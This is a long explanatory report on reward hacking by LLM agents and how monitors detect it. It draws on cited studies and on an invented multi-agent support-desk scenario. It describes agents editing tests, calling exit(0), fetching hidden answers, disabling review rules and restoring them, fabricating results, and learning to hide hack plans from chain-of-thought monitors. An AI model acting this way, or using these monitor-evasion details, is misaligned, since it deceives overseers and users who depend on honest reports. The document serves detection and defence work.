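# Reward hacking by LLM agents in production: how it is detected and how quickly it can be stopped

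## What reward hacking is and what a monitor can see

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without accomplishing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. An agent may take dozens of steps with nobody watching, so the people responsible for it rely on monitors, systems that read the record of a run or the model's internal activity and flag suspected misbehaviour.

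The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) gives a typical example. A company asks an agent to repair a program and checks the repair with automatic tests. The agent leaves the bug in place and edits the tests until they pass. The tests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wanted, and the agent has satisfied the proxy without repairing the program. "Hacking" here describes the outcome of a badly specified task or a check with a gap in it. As Exame points out, the word doesn't imply human intent to cheat.

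*AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking and sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the score is flawed, and the agent maximises it in a way the rules allow. In the other, the score is reasonable but the environment is too permissive. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a case of the second kind in *FrogNano*, where they evaluated a small coding agent on old bugs from public projects. Given a bug in the web framework Django, the agent used its network connection to fetch the project's own fix for that bug, then submitted the same change. The code was correct and passed the hidden tests, but the evaluation was meant to measure whether the agent could work out the repair itself.

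Researchers differ in what they count as a reward hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files, even if the submitted solution is correct. Kim and colleagues record separately whether the agent did something forbidden and whether that could have changed the score, because their benchmark overwrites the agent's edits to the graded tests. Hack rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same rule.

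### Honest failure, false success and outside attack

An agent can also get a high score on unfinished work by accident. Kezendirane (2026) built an evaluation around this problem in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent must check fictional orders against delivery records, and it sees a score equal to the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can game that score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without checking them.

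A perfect score can hide both reward hacking and careless work, as three scripted runs on six orders show. One agent recorded all six orders from real evidence but got two quantities wrong and left one entry unsupported. Another did three orders and marked all six complete. A third did three and deleted the other three from its list. All three runs scored 1.0, although only half the work in each was right. Kezendirane tells them apart by replaying each run, undoing the suspect step and recomputing the score. The score drops to 0.5 for the two gamed runs but stays at 1.0 for the careless one, which had no manipulation to undo. The method labels only behaviour and cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

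Honest failures are far more common than hacks, so a monitor that treats every inflated score as manipulation buries its reviewers in false alarms.

A mistaken claim of success differs from reward hacking. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and found it in 616 of 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark. The automatic check marked every one of those runs as failed, so the false claims raised no scores and misled only whoever read the closing message. Kim and colleagues also exclude unverified claims of success from their count of hacks.

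Reward hacking starts with the agent, whereas an outside attack starts with someone else, who might plant instructions in a web page the agent will read or steal the agent's credentials. An outside attack need not involve any measure of success. Because reward hacking comes from the agent, *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as the adversary in designing its defences. The same event can be both reward hacking and an outside attack. *Breaking Bad* (2026) cites agents on an effectively impossible benchmark that escaped their sandbox and hacked another company, which was an outside attack on that company and a case of reward hacking for the benchmark's owner.

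### Why training teaches it, and why fixed agents still do it

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a common kind of training task for coding agents. Developers take a bug that has already been fixed in a public repository, restore the code to its state before the fix, and reward the agent if hidden tests pass at the end. The reward depends only on the tests, so training reinforces any behaviour that passes them, just as it would a real fix.

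Kim and colleagues had their model attempt each task eight times and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that under such a scheme only one attempt in eight passes, because the agent wrote special cases for the test inputs. Its reward is 1 and the average is 0.125, so it scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, leaving aside a penalty for length. An honest fix would have received the same score. The update then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in that attempt.

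*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that moves a model towards outputs that raise r̃, the proxy used in training, while lowering r*, what the developers want. Automatic checks such as unit tests are narrow, even though they look safer than human ratings, because they reward the final answer regardless of how the agent reached it.

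A deployed agent usually has fixed weights, so no reward updates them, but it can still hack whenever it can see a score, a test or a target. In Kezendirane's evaluation, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, tried to game the visible score in 14 of 60 runs without any suggestion that it do so, and 12 of those attempts raised the score. In a pilot, telling the agent that only the visible score counted made little difference (7 of 30 runs, against 5 of 30 without the hint). These are weak agents on one artificial task, and the rate was much lower when a different small model ran a modified version of the task, with only 4 attempts in 288 completed runs.

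A task with no honest solution can also push an agent toward reward hacking. In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), some test files require two different outputs for the same input, and the agent is told not to change them. The agent can pass these tests by writing a function that counts its calls and returns a different output on the second one. Feedback that an agent receives while working may strengthen such habits without retraining.

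### What a monitor reads

The full record of one agent's run, its trajectory, holds several kinds of evidence, and a monitor may read only some of them.

The final output is the least a monitor can read. It can be enough when the hack is in the code itself, such as a function that returns a stored answer, but often it shows no trace of the hack. The agent that deleted orders from its list could truthfully report that everything on the list was complete. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same entity. It found the public repository behind the task, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Another agent built a real matching procedure from the data. Both got full marks, and no one could have told them apart by comparing their outputs with the reference answers.

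A log of actions (the tool calls and what they returned) would show that download. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar signs for coding agents, such as fetching patch files and searching the web for the exact title of a bug report. Such signs can be hard to interpret. An agent that reads a project's history to see when a bug appeared is doing ordinary debugging, but it can use much the same commands to read a later commit that contains the fix, which is a leak. Kim and colleagues tell their LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess trajectories, that most of the runs their simple rules flag are false positives.

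A monitor can also describe an action accurately but fail to recognize it as reward hacking. Kezendirane scripted runs in which the agent raised the fraction of orders completed by adding extra orders to its list and completing those. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described this accurately but flagged none of 25 such runs, even when its prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

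Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, sometimes contains an explicit plan to hack. But the text does not always reflect what drives the behaviour. *Breaking Bad* cites work by Anthropic's interpretability team in which an internal state resembling desperation made hacking more likely and could do so without any sign of emotion in the text.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text, so only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. OpenAI uses probes as the first filter on much of its agents' activity, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still testing whether probes detect unfamiliar kinds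 of misbehaviour, so it also sends on a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag.

A monitor can also use records from outside the trajectory, such as network logs and the host machine's record of which files changed. In Zheng and colleagues' evaluation, a system with access to such records was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a loophole or merely had one available, while a detector limited to the transcript was 36% accurate. The comparison comes from the people who built the system, but there is a plausible reason for the gap, which is that a transcript omits much of what happens on the host. Outside records can also fail to reveal a hack. In the telecom case, every file arrived in the right place through the permitted route, so identifying the hack required judging what the agent had downloaded.

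### Recall, false-positive rate and coverage

Three numbers measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real hacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest trajectories it flags. Coverage is the share of agent activity it examines.

In a hypothetical week, a company's agents produce 10,000 trajectories and its monitor reads 9,000 of them, which is 90% coverage. Those 9,000 include 50 hacks and 8,950 honest trajectories. The monitor flags 40 of the hacks and 179 of the honest trajectories.

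| | Hacks | Honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 179 |
| Read, not flagged | 10 | 8,771 |
| Share flagged | 80% (recall) | 2% (false-positive rate) |

Even with a 2% false-positive rate, fewer than one alert in five is a real hack, because honest runs far outnumber hacks. Suppose also that the 1,000 unread trajectories contain 30 hacks. The monitor has then found only 40 of the 80 hacks, or half, although its recall on the trajectories it reads would still be 80%.

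A monitor that catches more reward hacking attempts usually raises more false alarms too. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter monitor in Kezendirane's study caught 13 of 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Even a better detector can't catch misbehaviour where it isn't running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Diario TI reports that OpenAI admitted the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where it had no misbehaviour monitors running.

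### Why the setting matters

An agent is in production when it does real work for users or staff. This is usually called internal deployment when the staff are the developer's own. In an evaluation, someone gives the agent a task in order to measure it, and in training, the score is also used to update the model. A detection result from one of these settings may not hold in another.

What counts as a hack can differ between an evaluation and production. The agent that fetched Django's own fix broke the rules of an evaluation, but a company with the same bug would probably be glad to have the official repair. The evidence available to a monitor also differs. The judge in that study had the reference solution and a list of the hidden test files, while a company whose agent is fixing a new bug has neither.

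The hacks that researchers study also differ from those in ordinary work, because researchers often build tasks that invite hacks or prompt a model to produce them. Kezendirane cites work by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on prompted examples often failed on hacks that arose during training. Zheng and colleagues' human reviewers found hacks in 69% of the trajectories they examined, but the collection includes deliberately elicited hacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often hacks occur in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues warn that if a monitor's verdict feeds back into the reward during training, the model can learn to satisfy the monitor. A model with fixed weights is not under this pressure.

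### Finding a hack and stopping one

People use monitors to learn that a hack occurred, so that they can repair the test, correct the result or change the training, and to halt the agent before it does more harm. Only halting the agent needs speed. An alert the next morning may be soon enough if the agent edited tests on an unreleased branch, but if it stole credentials, they may already be in use by then.

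OpenAI's monitoring system reflects this division. A security investigator (itself an AI agent) looks for cases that require intervention, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, according to Diario TI. The system is meant to let responders intervene before incidents escalate, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI's earlier monitor, from March 2026, checked actions after they had happened, and SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that lower latency could eventually allow checks before an action takes place.

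A detector can run quickly and still flag hacking late. Advani's simplest classifier takes about a millisecond per trajectory, thousands of times less than an LLM judge, but it classifies runs that have already ended. Two measures matter for stopping an agent, and both start at the first hacking action. Detection latency is the time until the alert, and interruption time is the time until the agent can no longer act.

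## What reward hacking looks like in a workflow of several agents

Companies often divide a job among several agents, so that one plans the work, another does it and a third checks the result. Reward hacking can then extend across several trajectories, and a monitor that reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. The example below and all its numbers are invented.

### An invented support desk

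A software company hands its customer support to three agents. The planner reads new tickets and assigns them. The resolver investigates each ticket, replies to the customer and closes it. The checker approves or rejects each closure, but it reads only the resolver's summary. All three can read and write a shared memory, a file of notes about what worked on earlier tickets. The company judges the agents on the share of tickets they close that stay closed for 24 hours, and the agents can see this figure.

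The target has a loophole for duplicate tickets. When the resolver closes a ticket as a duplicate of an older one, the ticket system sends the customer's later replies to the older ticket. The new ticket therefore stays closed however often the customer complains, and the older ticket's 24 hours ran out long ago. Closing a ticket as a duplicate takes seconds and almost always counts as a success.

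| Time | Agent | Logged event |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2, 09:02 | Planner | Assigns ticket 318, "Wrong tax on exported invoices", and marks it as hard |
| 09:03 | Resolver | Opens 318 and runs a test export, which times out |
| 09:09 | Resolver | Closes 318 as a duplicate of ticket 207, "Export is slow". Summary: "Compared with 207, same fault, customer informed" |
| 09:10 | Checker | Reads the summary and approves |
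| 09:11 | Resolver | Writes to shared memory: "Export faults: close as duplicate of 207, passes check" |
| Day 3, 10:40 | Planner | Reads the note and assigns ticket 352, "Export drops last page", as a likely duplicate of 207 |
| 10:41 | Resolver | Closes 352 with the same summary |
| 10:42 | Checker | Reads the summary and approves |
| Day 6, 14:20 | Resolver | Changes the title of 207 to "Export and account faults" |
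| 14:22 | Resolver | Closes ticket 471, "Cannot reset password", as a duplicate of 207 with the same summary |

The resolver never opened ticket 207 before the first two closures, so it can't have compared anything with it.

The desk receives 200 tickets a day. Three days after each ticket arrives, the company asks the customer whether the problem is solved. The agents never see the answers. For simplicity, we assume every customer replies.

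| Day | Closed and not reopened | Duplicate closures | Checker's rejections | Customers whose problem is solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 (75%) | 8 | 9 | 72% |
| 4 | 158 (79%) | 22 | 4 | 69% |
| 7 | 174 (87%) | 46 | 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 188 (94%) | 70 | 0 | 60% |

From day 1 to day 10, the closing rate rises by 19 points while the customer measure falls by 12. The resolver makes 62 more duplicate closures on day 10 than on day 1. Of these, 38 add to the number of closed tickets and 24 replace ordinary closures, which drop from 142 to 118. Customers are worse off because the resolver has stopped working on some problems it used to solve.

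### Why each agent looks normal alone

A monitor reading the planner's trajectory would see an agent consult its notes and pass on a suggestion that seems sensible, because support desks do get duplicates (eight on day 1 here). The checker's trajectory looks just as ordinary. Its job is to assess the summary, which describes what a proper duplicate closure involves, and it cannot learn from anything it reads that the comparison never took place.

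The resolver should have opened ticket 207, and the evidence that it didn't is a tool call missing from its trajectory. By day 3 even this omission looks innocent, because the planner has already labelled the ticket a likely duplicate. An LLM judge could reasonably conclude that the resolver relied too readily on the planner's label. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found omissions harder to detect than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to check the entire transcript. In a workflow of three agents, the judge would have to check three entire transcripts.

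Some of the sessions Transluce examined resemble parts of the invented case. In one, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to other agents) noticed that a subagent had failed, made the changes itself and marked the work as a success. In another, an agent had to interview the user and record the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The question tool was faulty and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each, saved the file and showed the user a summary of decisions the user had never made. The user objected, but an agent that received only the file would have had no reason to doubt it.

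### Signals in the combined log

The clearest sign of trouble is a divergence between the two measures. *Specification Gaming in Production AI Agents*, an engineer's blog post, lists this first among the things to monitor and advises starting any investigation with the highest-scoring cases, where gaming often concentrates. The divergence can take days to show, though. In the example, the first false closure happens on day 2, and customers' answers arrive three days late. If the company investigates once the customer measure has fallen by seven points, it starts on day 10, when day 7's result arrives, eight days after the first hack. The fall could also have an innocent cause, such as a faulty software release that brings in harder tickets.

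A claim without a matching tool call is much quicker to find. A short program could check every summary that mentions a comparison for a call that opened the other ticket. It would catch ticket 318 within seconds of its closure. *Six ways our four-agent system tried to lie to itself* (Dutch AI Agents, 2026) describes a similar rule in a small live system. One agent had reported a finished file and a commit (a saved change in version control), but neither existed. After that, the other agents accepted such reports only once they had looked up both, which takes about ten seconds. This kind of check confirms only that something happened, so the resolver could still pass by opening ticket 207 and ignoring its contents.

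The change to ticket 207's title on day 6 is a different sort of evidence because it is an edit to the records that make the closures look right. Some edits of this kind leave no trace in the final state. Transluce describes a coding agent whose project required a reviewer's approval before any change could enter the main branch. The agent switched the requirement off, merged its own change and switched the requirement back on. Comparing the settings before and after would have shown no difference, so a monitor has to read the history of changes. In other sessions, agents wrote entries in execution logs that only independent agents should have edited, so a monitor also needs at least one log that the agents can't write to.

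Repeated wording is weaker evidence, since support staff use templates too. But tickets about tax errors, missing pages and forgotten passwords should not all have the same seven-word summary. If the phrase also appears in the planner's assignments, that suggests a common source. The company can search the shared memory for the phrase, find who wrote the note and when, and trace it back to ticket 318.

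Finally, the checker has stopped rejecting anything. On day 1 it rejected about 6% of closures. If it still rejected 6% and each decision were independent, the chance of 188 approvals in a row on day 10 would be 0.94 to the power of 188, or about 1 in 100,000. The resolver might have become better at its job. The company can test this by mixing in a few closures it knows are wrong and seeing whether the checker rejects them.

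Most of these signals are easier to see if the company groups its logs by ticket instead of by agent, because the planner's note, the missing tool call, the summary and the approval then appear together.

### How the habit spreads without retraining

Nobody retrains the agents in this example, so the resolver has the same weights on day 10 as on day 1. Only the text it reads before acting has changed. Pan and colleagues named this effect in-context reward hacking in a 2024 paper. It depends on a feedback loop in which the agent acts, receives the result as text, and adjusts its next action to improve the result. If the result is a proxy for the goal, repeated adjustment can raise the proxy at the expense of the goal.

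*Specification Gaming in Production AI Agents*, a blog post that lists the 2024 paper among its references, describes a social media agent that sees how much engagement its posts attract and makes them more and more inflammatory. Another agent writes summaries and sees its ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text. It can raise the score while its prose becomes barely readable. The blog post gives no measurements for either case. It also points out that an evaluation on a fixed set of inputs will miss this behaviour, because the agent gets no feedback on what it does there. The company in the example could have tested its resolver on a thousand old tickets before launch and seen only honest closures.

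Shared memory extends the loop from one agent to several. The planner learns from the resolver's note both what to do and that the checker accepts it. A second resolver that started work on day 9 would read the same note and might never try to solve an export fault. Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody gave them. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board while solving tasks.

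The most direct evidence on this kind of spread is a November 2026 Newsroom America item about research with ties to Harvard. It reported that 94% of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a shortcut that another agent had got accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only legitimate work. If the result holds, a note such as "passes check" could strongly influence what other agents do. But the item comes from an automated newsroom, which is weak support for so large an effect.

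An agent can also start out with the tendency to hack. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that several standard models, including Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, hacked successfully on more than half of a group of synthetic tasks without any fine-tuning for the experiment. Success on these tasks required serious harm and evasion of oversight. This result doesn't show that a feedback loop strengthens the tendency.

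Task difficulty also seems to matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tool tasks that offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a key finding was that models that don't hack on the standard tasks may do so on harder versions. This would fit a resolver that starts hacking on the tickets it can't solve. It also means a trial on easy tickets would reassure the company too much.

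### How often agents hack in tests

Nearly all published rates of reward hacking come from evaluations. The best-known early ones are from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them, which shows that they had not misunderstood the task.

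METR found hacking in 1–2% of all task attempts, according to Longterm Wiki, but OpenAI's o3 hacked 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the scoring function. *Specification Gaming in Production AI Agents* reports hacking in 30.4% of runs on competitive engineering tasks. If the 43-fold difference and the 30.4% rate come from the same comparison, o3's rate without a visible scoring function was about 0.7%. The agents on the invented support desk can see their target, so the higher rate is more relevant to them.

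Reward hacking remained common when METR tried adding instructions against it to the prompt for one task. The original prompt led to hacking in 80% of runs, according to a table that Rogero reproduces. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" brought it to 70%. With a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests few runs or heavy rounding, so the differences between wordings may mean little.

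A larger test a year later found a stronger effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark under three prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four the prompt increased cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so a monitor that watched only for searches would have overstated the improvement. The study comes from Dreadnode, a security company that sells related products.

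In the same study, the cheating rate depends on whether it is calculated over all runs or only those that passed. Without any warning, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. So 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating, which is 37.1% of the runs that passed. Kouremetis puts the 37.1% figure first. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs.

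Other evaluations from 2026 are also hard to combine. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted any action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. On its cybersecurity tests, the institute found attempts at such actions in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's. Rogero cites a METR evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. He also cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on another benchmark came from retrieving a known answer. Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more often.

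On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published the broadest recent comparison, covering 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But rates can vary widely between models from the same developer. Google's newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs.

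According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs its scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking includes crossing a boundary like this as well as tampering with a score.

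With 25 scenarios and five repeats, each model makes at least 125 runs, so a single cheating run can add as much as 0.8% to its rate. Scenarios with several variants add more runs, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) may still come from very few runs. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to come from so few. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan gives the lowest rate as 0.7% and doesn't explain the difference.

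Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers, so some of the companies in the ranking may be its customers, and it developed 12 of the tracker's other benchmarks with Nvidia. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Nvidia's open-weight models were nonetheless among the worst for reward hacking. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check individual verdicts.

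These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in production. Gray Swan chose 25 situations in which cheating was possible and weighted them equally, whereas the share of ordinary tasks that allow cheating is unknown. A support desk that runs GPT-6.2 Astra therefore can't assume that 0.8% of its closures are false.

### What real use shows so far

The best public evidence from real work is Transluce's study of about 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own staff. An LLM judge read each transcript, and a second model argued against every finding the judge marked as severe. Behaviour counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened a check on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained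 severe overselling, in which it gave a falsely favourable account of its work.

Monitor evasion and overselling both include behavior that is not reward hacking. Monitor evasion covers an agent that edits a failing test until it passes, but also one that skips a required review to save time. Overselling includes false claims of success that raise no score. The rates also depend on who was using the agents. Many sessions had no review to evade, which lowers the average. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. A company with detailed rules might therefore find more violations than one with none, even if their agents behaved identically.

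Practitioners describe workflows with several agents in more detail, but their accounts are unverified. Dutch AI Agents describe a system of four agents that shared a cryptocurrency wallet and would all stop when the money ran out. One agent was told in its instructions that it had live access to the social network X, but the software gave it no such tool. It invented posts instead, and when the other agents demanded proof, it produced more detailed posts that were also false. Claude, one of the agents in the system, signed the account, and the project's repository is private, so outsiders can't check most of it. The account also describes an agent making false claims under pressure rather than gaming a target. *Specification Gaming in Production AI Agents* is closer to the subject, but despite its title it names no customer whose agents gamed a target.

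There is very little documented evidence from customers' systems, and no published audit appears to measure how often agents game business targets such as closed tickets. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers found most of the known cases after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. A company would find its own version of the duplicate tickets only if it looked for them, and it would then have little reason to publish what it found, so the shortage of documented cases is poor evidence that they are rare.

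## 2025: catching reward hacks by reading the model's reasoning

The signals in the support-desk example all come from logs of what the agents did. A model's chain of thought can reveal a hack more plainly, and in March 2025 OpenAI researchers measured the difference in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al.). The models they studied are long out of date, but later work on monitors still builds on the paper's two main findings, both of which come from training runs rather than production.

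### The March 2025 study

OpenAI was training a reasoning model from the same family as o3-mini, which writes long chains of thought. The model worked as an agent on programming tasks and earned reward when its code passed unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Two hacks spread widely during training.

One hack used the command exit(0), which ends a program and reports success. The agent's code stopped before all the tests had run, and the grading software counted the early exit as a pass. The other hack raised SkipTest, which makes Python's testing tools skip a test. The grading software didn't count a skipped test as a failure, so the agent could earn the reward without solving the task. Some hacks were specific to one task. For example, an agent rewrote a checking function called verify so that it always returned true.

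The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than the one it was checking. The researchers gave one version the whole trajectory and another the same trajectory without the reasoning. Recall on the two widespread hacks was 95% with the reasoning and 60% without it. A call to exit(0) can look like ordinary code, but it is hard to misread when the agent has just written that it wants to get around the tests.

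These recall figures cover two hacks that were already understood. Once a developer knows about exit(0), a text search will find most uses of it. A monitor is more valuable for hacks that nobody has listed yet, but its recall on those is unknown because measuring it would require a complete list of them. The result with GPT-4o was still encouraging because it meant the monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent.

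*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's plans often appear in its reasoning. First, a transformer, the usual design for language models, performs a limited number of internal steps for each piece of text it produces, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the written text. Second, models often reason in writing out of habit, even when they don't need to. Monitoring that depends on this habit is less secure because further training could change it.

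### How a penalty teaches a model to hide a hack

Baker and colleagues reduced the reward whenever a monitor detected a plan to hack in the model's reasoning. Light training against the monitor produced agents that were both more capable and better behaved. With more training, the monitor stopped detecting such plans, but the agents kept hacking at a significant rate. The researchers called this obfuscated reward hacking.

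A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if the monitor flags it. A hack always passes, and an honest attempt passes 30% of the time and is never flagged. The example uses the study's two recall figures as the flag rates for hacks, assuming that a hack with uninformative reasoning is as hard to spot as one with its reasoning removed. The other numbers are invented.

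| Attempt | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, with the plan written out | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Hack, with no plan in the reasoning | 100% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Honest attempt | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |

The penalty helps early in training, when the model writes out a plan for nearly every hack. It makes these hacks earn less reward than honest work, so training pushes the model towards honest work.

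But a model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next, and sooner or later it hacks after writing only that it will tidy up the function and finish. That attempt earns an average reward of 0.40, more than either alternative, so training reinforces both the hack and the reasoning that left it out. After many updates like this, the model hacks often and rarely mentions it. The penalty applies to what the monitor can detect, and training favours whatever avoids the penalty, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

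A developer who watches only the monitor's flags can't tell this outcome from success, because flags become rare in both cases. The example also suggests that easier tasks could help. If honest attempts passed half the time, they would earn 0.50, more than even the silent hack.

### Monitors inside the training loop

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties in more detail in their ICML paper *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments with loopholes. In the coding environment, the model could redefine run_tests(), the function that graded its work. In a medical chat, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess at a diagnosis. In the third, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by adding details, many of them false. The model wrote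 no chain of thought, so the monitors checked its answers or its internal activity. The study therefore shows how training defeats monitors in general, but provides no direct evidence about hidden reasoning.

In the coding environment, penalising flagged answers failed to prevent reward hacking in most runs, whether the flags came from an LLM judge or an activation probe. With the judge, more of the model's hacks included reassuring text. The share with an explanation after the code was 29%, compared with 5% without a monitor, and the share that printed labelled test cases was 21%, compared with 5%. Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the failure.

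The probe failed in two stages. The model first learned hacks that the probe had scored wrongly from the start. Then, once hacking was common, the model's internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text. The penalty alone was enough to cause this change, even though the model had no access to the probe's workings.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had started with equal or higher accuracy. The model can learn a real monitor's errors because the same trick produces the same mistake every time, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

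The size of the reward matters too. In the coding environment, a correct answer earned 3 points and code that ran earned another 0.5. With a 90%-accurate artificial monitor, a hack was worth 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. If the monitor were right only 70% of the time, the same calculation would give a hack 1.4 points, more than an honest attempt.

Four LLM judges scored about equally on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Switching to a different judge after training did not solve the problem. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three judges the model had never trained against.

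A developer can also filter flagged answers out of the training data instead of penalising them, so that they neither encourage nor discourage hacking. Filtering with the probe prevented the change in internal activity, but the model still learned hacks that the probe misclassified, and filtering with the judges brought no benefit. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier account of the project, reports that even with perfect labels, filtering left a hacking rate of 0.9%, compared with roughly zero with a penalty. The model kept overriding the grading function in answers that were also correct, and the filter let those through. An inaccurate filter can do more damage. In one run, it removed over half of the answers, so the hacks it had missed dominated the rest.

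Light penalties did nothing to stop the hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed more of it, but with the strongest setting, in which the penalty was large and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Hacking was also less common on easier problems, as in the example above. Without any monitor, 60% of runs on the easy problems ended in hacking, compared with every run on the hard ones.

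Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments, using more sensitive monitors, easier tasks, a more capable judge and filtering for the probes. In the medical chat, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe lowered it by only 9. That probe had detected 68% of the hacks in its training data but detected about 30% of those that appeared later.

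According to the conference listing for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%, but the November 2026 version concludes that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. The study also used only one small model, and the researchers knew the loopholes in advance, which made the monitors easier to design than they would be for a new hack.

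### Keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward

Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Under this approach, a monitor may read the reasoning and alert people, but its output should not be used in the reward. They called what developers give up by doing this a "monitorability tax".

A developer who leaves the model's reasoning alone can't simply train away a plan to hack that appears there. Someone has to repair the task instead, for example by making the grading software count skipped tests as failures. This takes longer and has to be repeated for each new loophole. The developer also gives up the early improvement that a light penalty can bring. Korbak and colleagues warn against an unconditional commitment to leave reasoning alone, because supervising it might make some models safer and might help with tasks whose results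 are hard to check.

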